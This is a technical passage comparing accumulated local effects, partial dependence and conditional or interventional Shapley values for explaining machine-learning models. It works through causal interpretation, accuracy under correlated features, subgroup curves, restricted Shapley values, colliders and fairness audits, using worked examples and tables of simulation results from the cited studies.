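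The height of an ALE curve is harder to interpret than its slope. A typical case with x1 = −2 has x2 = −1.6 and a prediction of 3.2. Changing only its x1 to 2 lowers the prediction to −3.2, although the ALE curve is equally high at both values of x1. Apley warns against reading the curve as the path of a single case across the whole range, even for additive models, because such a path leaves the region where the model has data.

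A second-order ALE surface shows the interaction between two features that the single-feature curves leave out. In this example, the surface is x1x2 − r(x1² + x2²)/2. Adding it to the average prediction and the two centred curves reproduces the model exactly.

### ALE as a direct effect

Zhao gives ALE a causal interpretation as an accumulated natural direct effect. For a feature with two values, Zhao's version is

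ALE(1) − ALE(0) = E[ f(1, X_C) − f(0, X_C) | X_S = 0 ]

which is the standard formula for Pearl's natural direct effect. In the earlier ten-row example with f = 10x1 + 20x2 + 10x1x2, where x1 causes x2, it gives 12, while PD rises by 15.

The formula requires three assumptions about confounding. The two that concern the output hold because the output is a fixed function of the inputs. The third is the independence condition under which the conditional curve shows the total effect, and it holds if no other feature causes X_S or shares a hidden cause with it. In the product example, the difference between the conditional curve and ALE would then be the effect that passes through x2.

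Suppose instead that x2 causes x1 in the ten-row population. Setting x1 to 0 everywhere then leaves x2 at 1 in half the rows, and the direct effect is 15, which matches the PD result. The value 12 is still the average effect of changing the entry for x1 in the rows where it is 0. This narrower interpretation needs no assumption about how the features are related, because it concerns only the model's inputs.

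When x1 has only two values, ALE also depends on which rows we move. Moving the five rows with x1 = 0 up gives 12, moving the five with x1 = 1 down gives 18, and moving all ten gives 15. For a continuous feature and a smooth model, this ambiguity disappears as the intervals shrink.

Even when Zhao's assumption holds, ALE does not give the natural direct effect of a large change. In the product example with r = 0.8, suppose x1 causes x2. If x1 goes from 0 to 2 while x2 keeps the values it had at x1 = 0, the average prediction doesn't change, because those values average zero. The natural direct effect is therefore 0, but ALE rises by 1.6. ALE sums the effects of small steps in x1, each measured on a different group of cases. No single intervention does this, because x2 adjusts to the new x1 after every step but the effect of that adjustment on the prediction is left out.

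Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, also treat ALE as a measure of direct effects on the model, and warn against interpreting the result as a causal effect in the real world. For example, ALE would show an effect of citrus in a model that predicts scurvy from citrus consumption. But boiled citrus juice did not protect sailors, because boiling degrades the vitamin C that prevents the disease.

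### Accuracy when features are correlated

The usual advice is to replace PD with ALE when features are strongly correlated. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends PD for independent inputs and calls ALE a "robust alternative" for dependent ones. Simulations partly support this advice.

ALE did clearly better than PD in Apley's own simulations. The decision tree described earlier was fitted to the outcome x1 + x2² with two almost equal features. It overestimated the outcome in the empty corner with low x1 and high x2, so the PD curve for x1 was much too high at low values of x1, while the ALE curve stayed close to the true line. Apley then fitted neural networks to 50 new datasets with some noise in the outcome. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

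For the bicycle rentals, a neural network's ALE curve for "feeling temperature", which allows for humidity and wind, peaks at about 26 degrees Celsius and then falls, while the PD curve keeps rising beyond 40 degrees. Apley prefers the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense. That is weaker evidence than the simulations, since nobody knows the true curve for the rentals. The network also has the actual temperature as an input, and both methods hold it fixed while changing the feeling temperature, whereas our common sense is about how heat as a whole affects cycling.

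Chang and Chang compared PD and ALE on six additive functions, for which both methods have the same correct answer. They used a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts the average outcome of the most similar training cases and so extrapolates poorly. The table gives the average error for each function, with the smaller error in bold.

| Function | PD, independent | ALE, independent | PD, high dependence | ALE, high dependence |
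|---|---|---|---|---|
| f0 | **0.031** | 0.109 | **0.116** | 0.122 |
| f1 | **0.064** | 0.145 | 0.277 | **0.211** |
| f2 | **0.213** | 0.399 | 0.352 | **0.337** |
| f3 | **0.093** | 0.293 | **0.204** | 0.282 |
| f4 | **0.358** | 1.131 | 1.902 | **1.604** |
| f5 | **0.201** | 0.250 | 0.254 | **0.245** |

PD was better on all six functions when the features were independent. Each method was better on three at what Chang and Chang call low dependence, and ALE was better on four at high dependence. Their construction implies a correlation between x1 and each other feature of about 0.94 at the low setting and 0.985 at the high one. ALE's advantage was therefore small even at correlations that most analysts would consider extreme.

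The sample sizes probably explain much of this. With 200 to 800 cases split into 40 intervals, ALE averaged over only 5 to 20 cases in each. Using fewer intervals would put more cases in each, but it can also increase the error. In another test, on a known function that grows rapidly away from the data, ALE's error was 5.0 with 40 intervals, 10.0 with five and 80.0 with one. With one interval, ALE moves every case across the whole range, as PD does.

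Chang and Chang propose a variant called A2D2E. It estimates each local slope from predictions at all the corners of a small cube around the case, instead of at two points. Its error was lower than ALE's for all six functions at every level of dependence, and lower than PD's for five of the six at high dependence. It needs 2^d predictions per case for d features, which is 256 for eight features and over a million for twenty.

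Heiß and colleagues also found a large advantage for ALE and a weakness in small samples. In their simulation with μ = x1 + x2²/2 + x1x2 and a correlation of 0.9, they compared each method with its own true curve. They fitted the model to all 1,250 cases for curves on training rows, and to 1,000 cases for curves on the 250 held-out rows.

| Model | Rows used for the curve | PD error for x1 | ALE error for x1 |
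|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned boosted trees | Training rows | 0.281 | 0.016 |
| Tuned boosted trees | Held-out rows | 0.301 | 0.047 |
| Tuned smooth-curve model | Training rows | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Tuned smooth-curve model | Held-out rows | 0.009 | 0.015 |

On the training rows, ALE's error for the boosted trees was about a seventeenth of PD's. For the smooth-curve model, which extrapolates well here because it has the right form, both methods had small errors, and PD did better on the held-out rows. The held-out set had only two or three rows per interval. For overfitted boosted trees on held-out rows, ALE's error for x2 was 0.60 and PD's was 0.39.

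These errors are measured against different curves. The true PD of x1 is the straight line x1, while its true ALE, before centring, is x1 + 0.45x1². The boosted trees estimated the ALE well and the PD poorly. An analyst who wants the PD of μ, for instance as a causal effect after adjustment for x2, cannot get it by switching to ALE, because PD requires the missing predictions.

Heiß and colleagues also simulated independent features, for which the true ALE and PD curves coincide. For x1 and overfitted boosted trees, the variance of the ALE curve across repeated training sets was 1.02, against 0.09 for PD. With tuned trees it was 0.034 against 0.022. So when there is no dependence to account for, ALE is more variable than PD, and the difference is much larger for overfitted models.

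A newer test measures how well an explanation reproduces the model's predictions. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, add up the feature effects for each case in unseen data and compare the sum with the model's prediction. They prove that the sum of the PD curves is the best additive summary if the features are independent, but not if they are dependent. Across 13 real datasets, 9 simulated designs and four types of model, the best method varied with feature dependence. SHAP was slightly worse than PD with independent features and came first on real data with dependent features.

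PD fails this test in the product example. With r = 0.8, the PD curves of x1 and x2 are both flat, so their sum reproduces none of the variation in f = x1x2, while the sum of the ALE curves leaves only 8 per cent of the variance unexplained. But the test measures agreement with predictions for cases that occur, so a low score does not mean that the PD curves are wrong. The curve for x1 is flat because setting x1 has no average effect on the prediction.

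Local effects can also measure a feature's importance. Zhu and Apley accumulate them along many paths through the data and take the variance of the resulting curves, so that opposite effects do not cancel. They compare this with measures that divide the variance of the predictions among the features. If f = x1 + x2 and the two standardised features have a correlation of −0.95, the variance of f is only 0.1. Dividing this variance between the features gives each almost no importance, although each has a coefficient of 1. In their tests, the new measure ranked features much as Shapley and permutation measures did when the model extrapolated well, and more reliably than they did when the model extrapolated poorly.

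### Separate curves for separate groups

Another way to avoid unlikely combinations is to draw separate PD curves for subgroups of the data. In the driving-licence example, the analyst can compute PD for adults alone. Both "yes" and "no" occur among adults, so this curve involves no licensed six-year-olds. Only "no" occurs among young children, so there is no curve to draw for them.

With early software, users had to choose the groups themselves. *ggRandomForests* (2016) plots predicted one-year survival against blood bilirubin for six groups of patients with different albumin levels. Later methods search for groups automatically. Herbinger and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Molnar and others that uses a decision tree to find regions in which the features are only weakly correlated. A PD curve within such a region extrapolates much less.

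In return, the analyst gives up a single curve for the population. Each curve covers only the values that occur in its group and is estimated from fewer cases. Averaging the group curves at a given value, weighted by group size, gives exactly the original PD, so recombining them would lose the benefit of grouping.

GADGET, a method by Herbinger and colleagues, divides the data for a different reason, to find regions in which the feature of interest affects all cases similarly. It starts with the whole dataset, chooses the split that brings the individual effects closest to their regional averages, and repeats this within each part. In a model of bicycle rentals, the effect of the hour of day differs between working days and other days, and a single PD curve hides this difference. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) uses regions in a similar way, but reports one average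 change in prediction per region instead of a curve.

For f = x1x2, splitting at x2 = 0 replaces the flat PD curve for x1 with two straight lines, with slopes of about 0.8 where x2 is positive and −0.8 where it is negative. These lines are more informative than any of the three single curves, but they still extrapolate. With a correlation of 0.8, only about 0.4 per cent of cases with x1 = −2 have a positive x2, yet the rising line extends to that value. GADGET can also use ALE or SHAP values as the individual effects. Using ALE addresses both the interaction and the extrapolation, but each region then needs enough cases to fill its intervals.

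### Shapley values restricted to plausible cases

The restricted value function of Taufiq and colleagues keeps Shapley values near the data by leaving out altered rows that fall outside a plausible region Z. In practice, they train a classifier g to recognise implausible rows and compute

v(S) = E[ f(X) g(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] / E[ g(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

where g is close to 1 inside Z and close to 0 outside. They suggest choosing Z as the region where the density of the data exceeds a threshold, or as the smallest region that contains a given share of the cases.

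The restriction protects v(S) against changes to the model outside Z. If two models differ by at most δ inside Z, their values of v(S) also differ by at most δ, however much the models differ elsewhere. Taufiq and colleagues prove that no other way of averaging with this kind of protection stays closer to the interventional distribution.

The first test of the method used a function that equals x1 and ignores x2, with a correlation of 0.85 between the features. The second test added 5x2 to the function outside a region containing 99.9 per cent of the data. The table gives the share of 500 cases in which x2 wrongly received the larger Shapley value.

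| Method | Original function | Altered outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, unrestricted | 0% | More than 50% |
| Interventional, restricted to Z | 4% | About 10% |

For the original function, conditioning wrongly ranked x2 first in more than 30 per cent of cases. The restricted version makes the same kind of mistake for a similar reason, but less often. Whether a row lies in Z depends on all its features together, so keeping only the rows in Z restores some of the association that the intervention removed.

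Taufiq and colleagues also used criminal records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. They built a classifier that relied only on race for plausible rows and only on two irrelevant columns for implausible ones. Unrestricted interventional values ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. With the restriction, race came first for most defendants and the irrelevant columns never did. The test favoured the method because the same region Z determined both where the classifier changed its behaviour and which rows the explanation left out. An auditor would have to guess where a deceptive model changes its behaviour, and the method does not protect against changes inside the chosen region.

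As the example with two equal features showed, the method can also credit an unused feature. Taufiq and colleagues prove that such a feature gets zero if Z is a box, with separate limits for each feature, and the unused feature always stays within its limits. But a box that contains licensed adults and unlicensed children must also contain licensed children. Excluding them requires a region of another shape, which the proof does not cover. A larger Z brings the values closer to ordinary interventional ones but lets in more implausible rows.

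## Explaining a model or learning about the data

ALE, subgroup curves and restricted Shapley values are all attempts to avoid the faults of both averages with one summary. Chen and colleagues argue that a single summary isn't necessary. They describe PD as "true to the model" and conditioning as "true to the data", and argue that the analyst should choose between them according to the application. They were replying to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, which treated the existence of two value functions as a basic flaw in Shapley explanations.

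### Four questions instead of two

*What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2023) makes two distinctions where Chen and colleagues make one. An explanation can be about the model or the phenomenon it models, and it can describe an association or the effect of an intervention. Together these distinctions give four possible questions, which Freiesleben illustrates with users of a model that predicts strokes.

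The ten-row population shows how the answers differ. Suppose the true average outcome is 10x1 + 20x2 and x2 influences x1. One model has learned this formula, and another, given only x1, has learned the correct averages, 4 and 26. The last two columns show the change when x1 goes from 0 to 1.

| Question | Who asks it about strokes | Model with x1 and x2 | Model with x1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association with the prediction | A physician who disagrees with a prediction | 22 | 22 |
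| Effect of an intervention on the prediction | An insurer who wants a model that nobody can game | 10 | 22 |
| Association with the outcome | A scientist looking for new risk factors | 22 | 22 |
| Effect of an intervention on the outcome | A patient who wants to lower the risk | 10 | 10 |

The conditional curve gives the first row and PD gives the second. The conditional curve also gives the third row, because both models predict the correct averages for the features they have. Conditioning is true to the data in the sense that it returns the same curve for both models. But someone who wants to learn about "the data" may be asking about the third row, where the answer is 22, or the fourth, where it is 10.

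Freiesleben's examples are open to debate. The physician wants to know which features the model focused on in making a prediction she disagrees with. If she means the features it used, she needs to intervene on the inputs, because conditioning also credits features the model does not use.

### Mortality, loans and genes

Chen and colleagues supported their position in 2020 with three examples. The first used US health survey data on 25,535 people and a linear model trained to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, so the PD Shapley value of body mass index was zero. With conditioning, body mass index received credit because it is correlated with the features in the model, and those features received less credit than when body mass index was not among the features being explained.

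The model stayed the same, so adding a column that it never used had changed the conditional explanation. If the model is f = x1 and the data also contain nine exact copies of x1 that the model ignores, any one of the ten columns reveals the prediction. Whichever is conditioned on first therefore receives all the credit. Each comes first equally often, so x1 receives only a tenth of the credit, and its share approaches zero as more copies are added. An analyst who conditions therefore has to decide which unused columns to include, whereas adding them never changes the PD values of the other features.

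The same example shows the limits of being true to the model. In this model, higher blood pressure lowers the predicted risk of death when the other features stay fixed. PD shows this effect correctly, but that effect is not a sound basis for medical advice.

For the loan example, Chen and colleagues used data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to train a logistic regression that predicts default. They ranked each applicant's features twice, by PD Shapley value and by conditional Shapley value. For each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their means, one at a time in ranked order, and measured how quickly the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with the PD ranking than with the conditional one.

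This outcome follows from the design. In a logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the features:

log odds = b0 + Σ b_j x_j

Replacing x_j with its mean lowers the log odds by b_j(x_j − E[X_j]), which is the PD Shapley value of x_j on this scale. Replacing inputs in descending order of these values therefore lowers the log odds at least as much after every step as any other order, so a conditional ranking could at best have tied. The experiment does illustrate a real danger of following a conditional ranking, which may start with an input that the model ignores, as in the earlier coin example.

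Real applicants, however, can't replace entries with averages or change their age. They can pay off a debt, but that also reduces their savings. To predict how the model would respond to such an action, we need the action's total effect on the prediction, which PD doesn't measure.

Freiesleben argues that advice to applicants should help them improve their actual qualification, not just the prediction. In the earlier example with X → Y → L, let X be an applicant's financial habits, Y the ability to repay and L a credit record that reflects that ability. PD gives both X and L a slope of 0.5. Tampering with the record to raise L by 1 raises the prediction by 0.5 but does not improve the ability to repay. Improving X by 1 raises Y by 1 and therefore L by 1, so the prediction rises by 1. Improving financial habits thus helps the applicant repay and also raises the prediction more than tampering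 does, a difference that PD alone would not show.

Chen and colleagues meant the gene example to show the advantage of conditioning. They took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. In a random ranking, about four of every hundred genes would be among the 40 used in the simulation. Both value functions did better, and conditioning found more of those 40 than PD did.

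The way the lasso selects genes helps explain this result. When several genes are highly correlated, it tends to keep one and drop the others, and the one it keeps may not be a true cause. Partial dependence then shows no effect for the true cause, whereas conditioning assigns some effect to every gene in the group. This helps when the lasso has kept the wrong gene, but when it has kept the right one, conditioning assigns effects to genes that have none.

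Replacing the lasso with an elastic net also solved the problem. The elastic net adds a penalty on squared coefficients to the lasso's penalty. If two identical genes need a combined coefficient of b, the squared penalty is b² when one gene has the whole coefficient and b²/2 when they split it equally, so the elastic net splits it equally. PD found more of the true genes with an elastic net than with a lasso, and Chen and colleagues judged this about as effective as using the conditional method with the lasso. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. A scientist who wants to learn about the data can therefore still use PD.

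Chen and colleagues hope that future work will rewrite models in terms of independent factors, for which the two averages agree. But doing so may not settle which factors deserve credit. In Zhao's example with random signs, we can write the output as X2 or as X1 × X2′, and the inputs are independent either way. When all the signs are 1, X1 receives nothing in the first version and half the prediction in the second.

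The gene simulation also left out a common difficulty, which is that the outcome can influence the features. In the simulation, the genes influenced the drug response and not the reverse. In medical data, many of the most useful features are symptoms and test results, which are effects of the disease that a model predicts.

### How conditioning creates an association

For such features, Martin and Haufe show that conditioning can produce misleading results even with unlimited data and a perfect model. In their breakfast example, glucose is a collider, because both the meal and diabetes raise it. They assume that 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, regardless of what they ate. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise in the glucose reading has a standard deviation of 10. Bayes' rule then gives, approximately,

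log odds of diabetes = 0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrates − 109.3)

Two patients both have a reading of 140 but ate different amounts. Here v(S) is the probability of diabetes given the features in S, which is also the conditional value function of a perfect model.

| | Carbohydrates 35 | Carbohydrates 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given nothing | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Probability given carbohydrates | 0.15 | 0.15 |
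| Probability given glucose | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Probability given both | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Conditional Shapley value of carbohydrates | 0.19 | −0.20 |
| Conditional Shapley value of glucose | 0.66 | 0.26 |

For the patient who ate more, the carbohydrate feature contributes nothing if it is added first. If it is added after glucose, it lowers the probability of diabetes from 0.61 to 0.21. Its average contribution is −0.20, although breakfast and diabetes are independent in the population. They are associated only among patients with the same glucose reading.

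cc-Shapley, which intervenes on the other features, gives carbohydrates a value of zero, because setting a patient's glucose removes the effect of both the meal and the disease on it. Nothing in the example causes the meal, so intervening on it gives the same probabilities as observing it, and glucose keeps its value of 0.26.

The one-feature conditional curve for carbohydrates is flat at 0.15 because it conditions on the meal alone, and it correctly describes how breakfast and diabetes are associated. The PD curve falls because a perfect model lowers its prediction when the meal is larger and the glucose reading is the same. The misleading value arises in the Shapley calculation, which also conditions on glucose.

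Looking at each feature alone can miss features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two independent coins scored 0 or 1. Their example doesn't quite work, because the average product is 0 when the first coin is 0 and 1/2 when it is 1. If we score the coins −1 and 1 instead, neither coin alone changes the average, but together they determine the product.

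Conditioning can also reverse a real association. In another simulation by Martin and Haufe, a higher body mass index raises the risk of diabetes. It also raises glucose and average blood sugar in other ways, so once those readings are known, a higher body mass index makes diabetes a less likely explanation for them. This second effect is so strong that a high body mass index appears to go with a lower risk in the conditional Shapley values. The cc-Shapley value has the correct sign because here it equals the change in risk from learning the body mass index alone.

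Martin and Haufe also report reversals in real data. They used the protein measurements that Loftus and colleagues had studied, this time to predict the level of the protein PKA. When considered alone, a high level of the protein PKC goes with slightly more PKA, but its conditional Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. Colliders in the published causal graph could explain the difference, but nobody knows the correct attributions for these cells, so this is weaker evidence than the simulations.

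The conditional value of −0.20 is still correct. It averages what a doctor learns about the diagnosis from the meal before and after knowing the glucose reading. A doctor should record the meal, because it can change the probability of diabetes from 0.61 to 0.21. But the minus sign is not evidence that people who eat large breakfasts are less likely to have diabetes.

The example also complicates Freiesleben's distinction between association and causation. A cc-Shapley value describes a feature's association with the outcome, not the effect of changing the feature. Glucose receives credit even though lowering it would not cure the disease. But computing the value requires a causal graph and the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. When features are effects of the outcome, even someone who only wants to describe associations may need causal knowledge to choose which associations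 to report.

### Audits, fraud analysts and confidence intervals

The choice between the two averages can change an explanation, but that does not show how often it changes a practical conclusion. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) compares the two averages in a fairness test that *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) introduced. The test computes the Shapley values for each person's prediction and trains a second model, the inspector, to predict the person's group from those values. If the inspector does better than chance, the Shapley values differ between the groups.

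Ferrara applied the test to linear models for four prediction tasks based on US census data. The inspector's score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 across the tasks. Within each task, the scores for PD and conditional values differed by at most about one millionth.

But comparing scores could hardly have revealed a difference, because the inspector was linear too. Chen and colleagues show that, with a linear model and a normal approximation, every conditional Shapley value is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. PD values are also weighted features plus constants. The two sets usually contain the same information in different linear combinations, which a linear inspector can undo. Its score would therefore be about the same for both, even if the explanations for individual people were very different.

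The inspector's coefficients should be more sensitive to such differences. For the income task, they were also almost identical, apart from one reversed sign that is probably a misprint. This suggests that the software returned nearly the same Shapley values with both settings. That would be surprising for features such as age and marital status, which are usually correlated, so the result needs checking before anyone relies on it. It is also weak evidence about forests or neural networks.

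*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice matters to people who make decisions. In the study, 37 participants judged cases of possible fraud, credit default and other risks. They saw a model's score and, in most conditions, a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. The researchers compared eight versions of the Shapley value against no explanation, across 3,735 case reviews.

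No version of the explanation reliably improved the accuracy of decisions. Compared with no explanation, conditional values raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by 58 per cent. PD values raised them by 11 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. Participants rated the two about equally clear. The version they rated clearest draws each missing feature separately, so it also ignores the correlations among the missing features.

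These findings are a reason not to choose an explanation because it makes people feel confident, but the choice of average may still affect accuracy. The results for conditional values are consistent with anything from a fall of about a third in the odds of a correct decision to a rise of more than 40 per cent. Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts.

The charts also showed approximate Shapley values, because the researchers used neural networks to compute them quickly. The network's top feature matched that of a slower, more exact calculation about 80 per cent of the time for PD, but only 63 per cent of the time for conditional values. The participants were therefore often more confident after seeing a conditional explanation whose top feature may have been wrong.

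Statistical significance cannot settle the choice either. Gnasso developed confidence intervals for a measure, based on conditional Shapley values, of how much each feature helps to predict a model's output. One simulation used the model f = 2x1 + x3 with standard normal features, where x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8 and x3 is independent of both. The term 2x1 has a variance of 4. On its own, x2 explains 64% of this variance, or 2.56, but it adds nothing once x1 is known. The importance of x2 is the average of 2.56 and 0, which is 1.28. The importance of x1 is the average of the 4 it explains on its own and the 1.44 it adds once x2 is known, which is 2.72. The PD version gives 4 to x1 and 0 to x2.

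In 60 simulated datasets of 500 cases each, the conditional intervals for x2 excluded zero every time, although the model never uses x2. The PD intervals excluded zero in only 5 per cent. Both results are correct for the quantity they estimate. But Gnasso also describes conditional importance as showing how the model uses its features internally, which this simulation contradicts.

The conditional intervals were also less reliable for the correlated features. Nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 77 per cent of the time for x1 and 70 per cent for x2. In another simulation with a correlation of 0.9, collecting more data did not solve this problem. Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the whole group when features are this strongly correlated, which also avoids dividing credit between them.

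### Proxies

In an audit for proxy discrimination, the two averages are most useful together. In the ten-row population, let x1 be a person's group, x2 their neighbourhood and f = 20x2 a lender's score. The PD curve for group is flat, so the score does not use group directly. The conditional curve for group rises from 4 to 16, so the two groups' average scores differ by 12. The PD curve for neighbourhood rises by 20, and the share of people with x2 = 1 is 0.6 higher in one group than in the other, so neighbourhood accounts for 20 × 0.6 = 12 points, the whole difference.

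A similar breakdown works for any model. If we average each feature's PD Shapley values within each group and subtract one group's averages from the other's, the results add up to the difference between the groups' average predictions. Here, neighbourhood's Shapley value averages 6 in one group and −6 in the other, while group's is zero for everyone. The breakdown uses PD to explain a difference that we see only by conditioning on group. Ferrara credits the idea to a 2020 paper by Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's creators.

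Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional Shapley values to detect a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, but note that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies. The size of these values is hard to interpret. For the case (1,1), learning the person's group raises the expected score by 6, from 10 to 16, but adds nothing once the neighbourhood is known, so the Shapley value for group is the average of 6 and 0, which is 3. If the dataset recorded neighbourhood in two identical columns, the value would fall to 2 with no change in how the lender treats anyone. An auditor who has the group column can compare average scores between groups directly.

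Two groups can have the same average prediction even when features have opposite effects on the predictions. Suppose two features are both higher in one group, and one raises the prediction while the other lowers it by the same amount. The PD and conditional curves for group are then both flat, but the features' PD Shapley values differ between the groups. Ferrara found a similar pattern in a model that predicts long commutes. A classifier given only the predictions could not distinguish Asian from Black respondents, scoring 0.50, while one given the Shapley values scored 0.68.

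An inspector that beats chance does not prove that the model treats the groups differently, although Ferrara takes it as proof. In a linear model, the PD Shapley values of any feature the model uses differ between groups whenever the feature does. A lender who applied the same income rule to everyone would fail the test if the groups had different incomes. Neither average can show whether income or neighbourhood is an acceptable reason for a lower score. That depends on the law and on whether the feature still predicts repayment among people in the same group.
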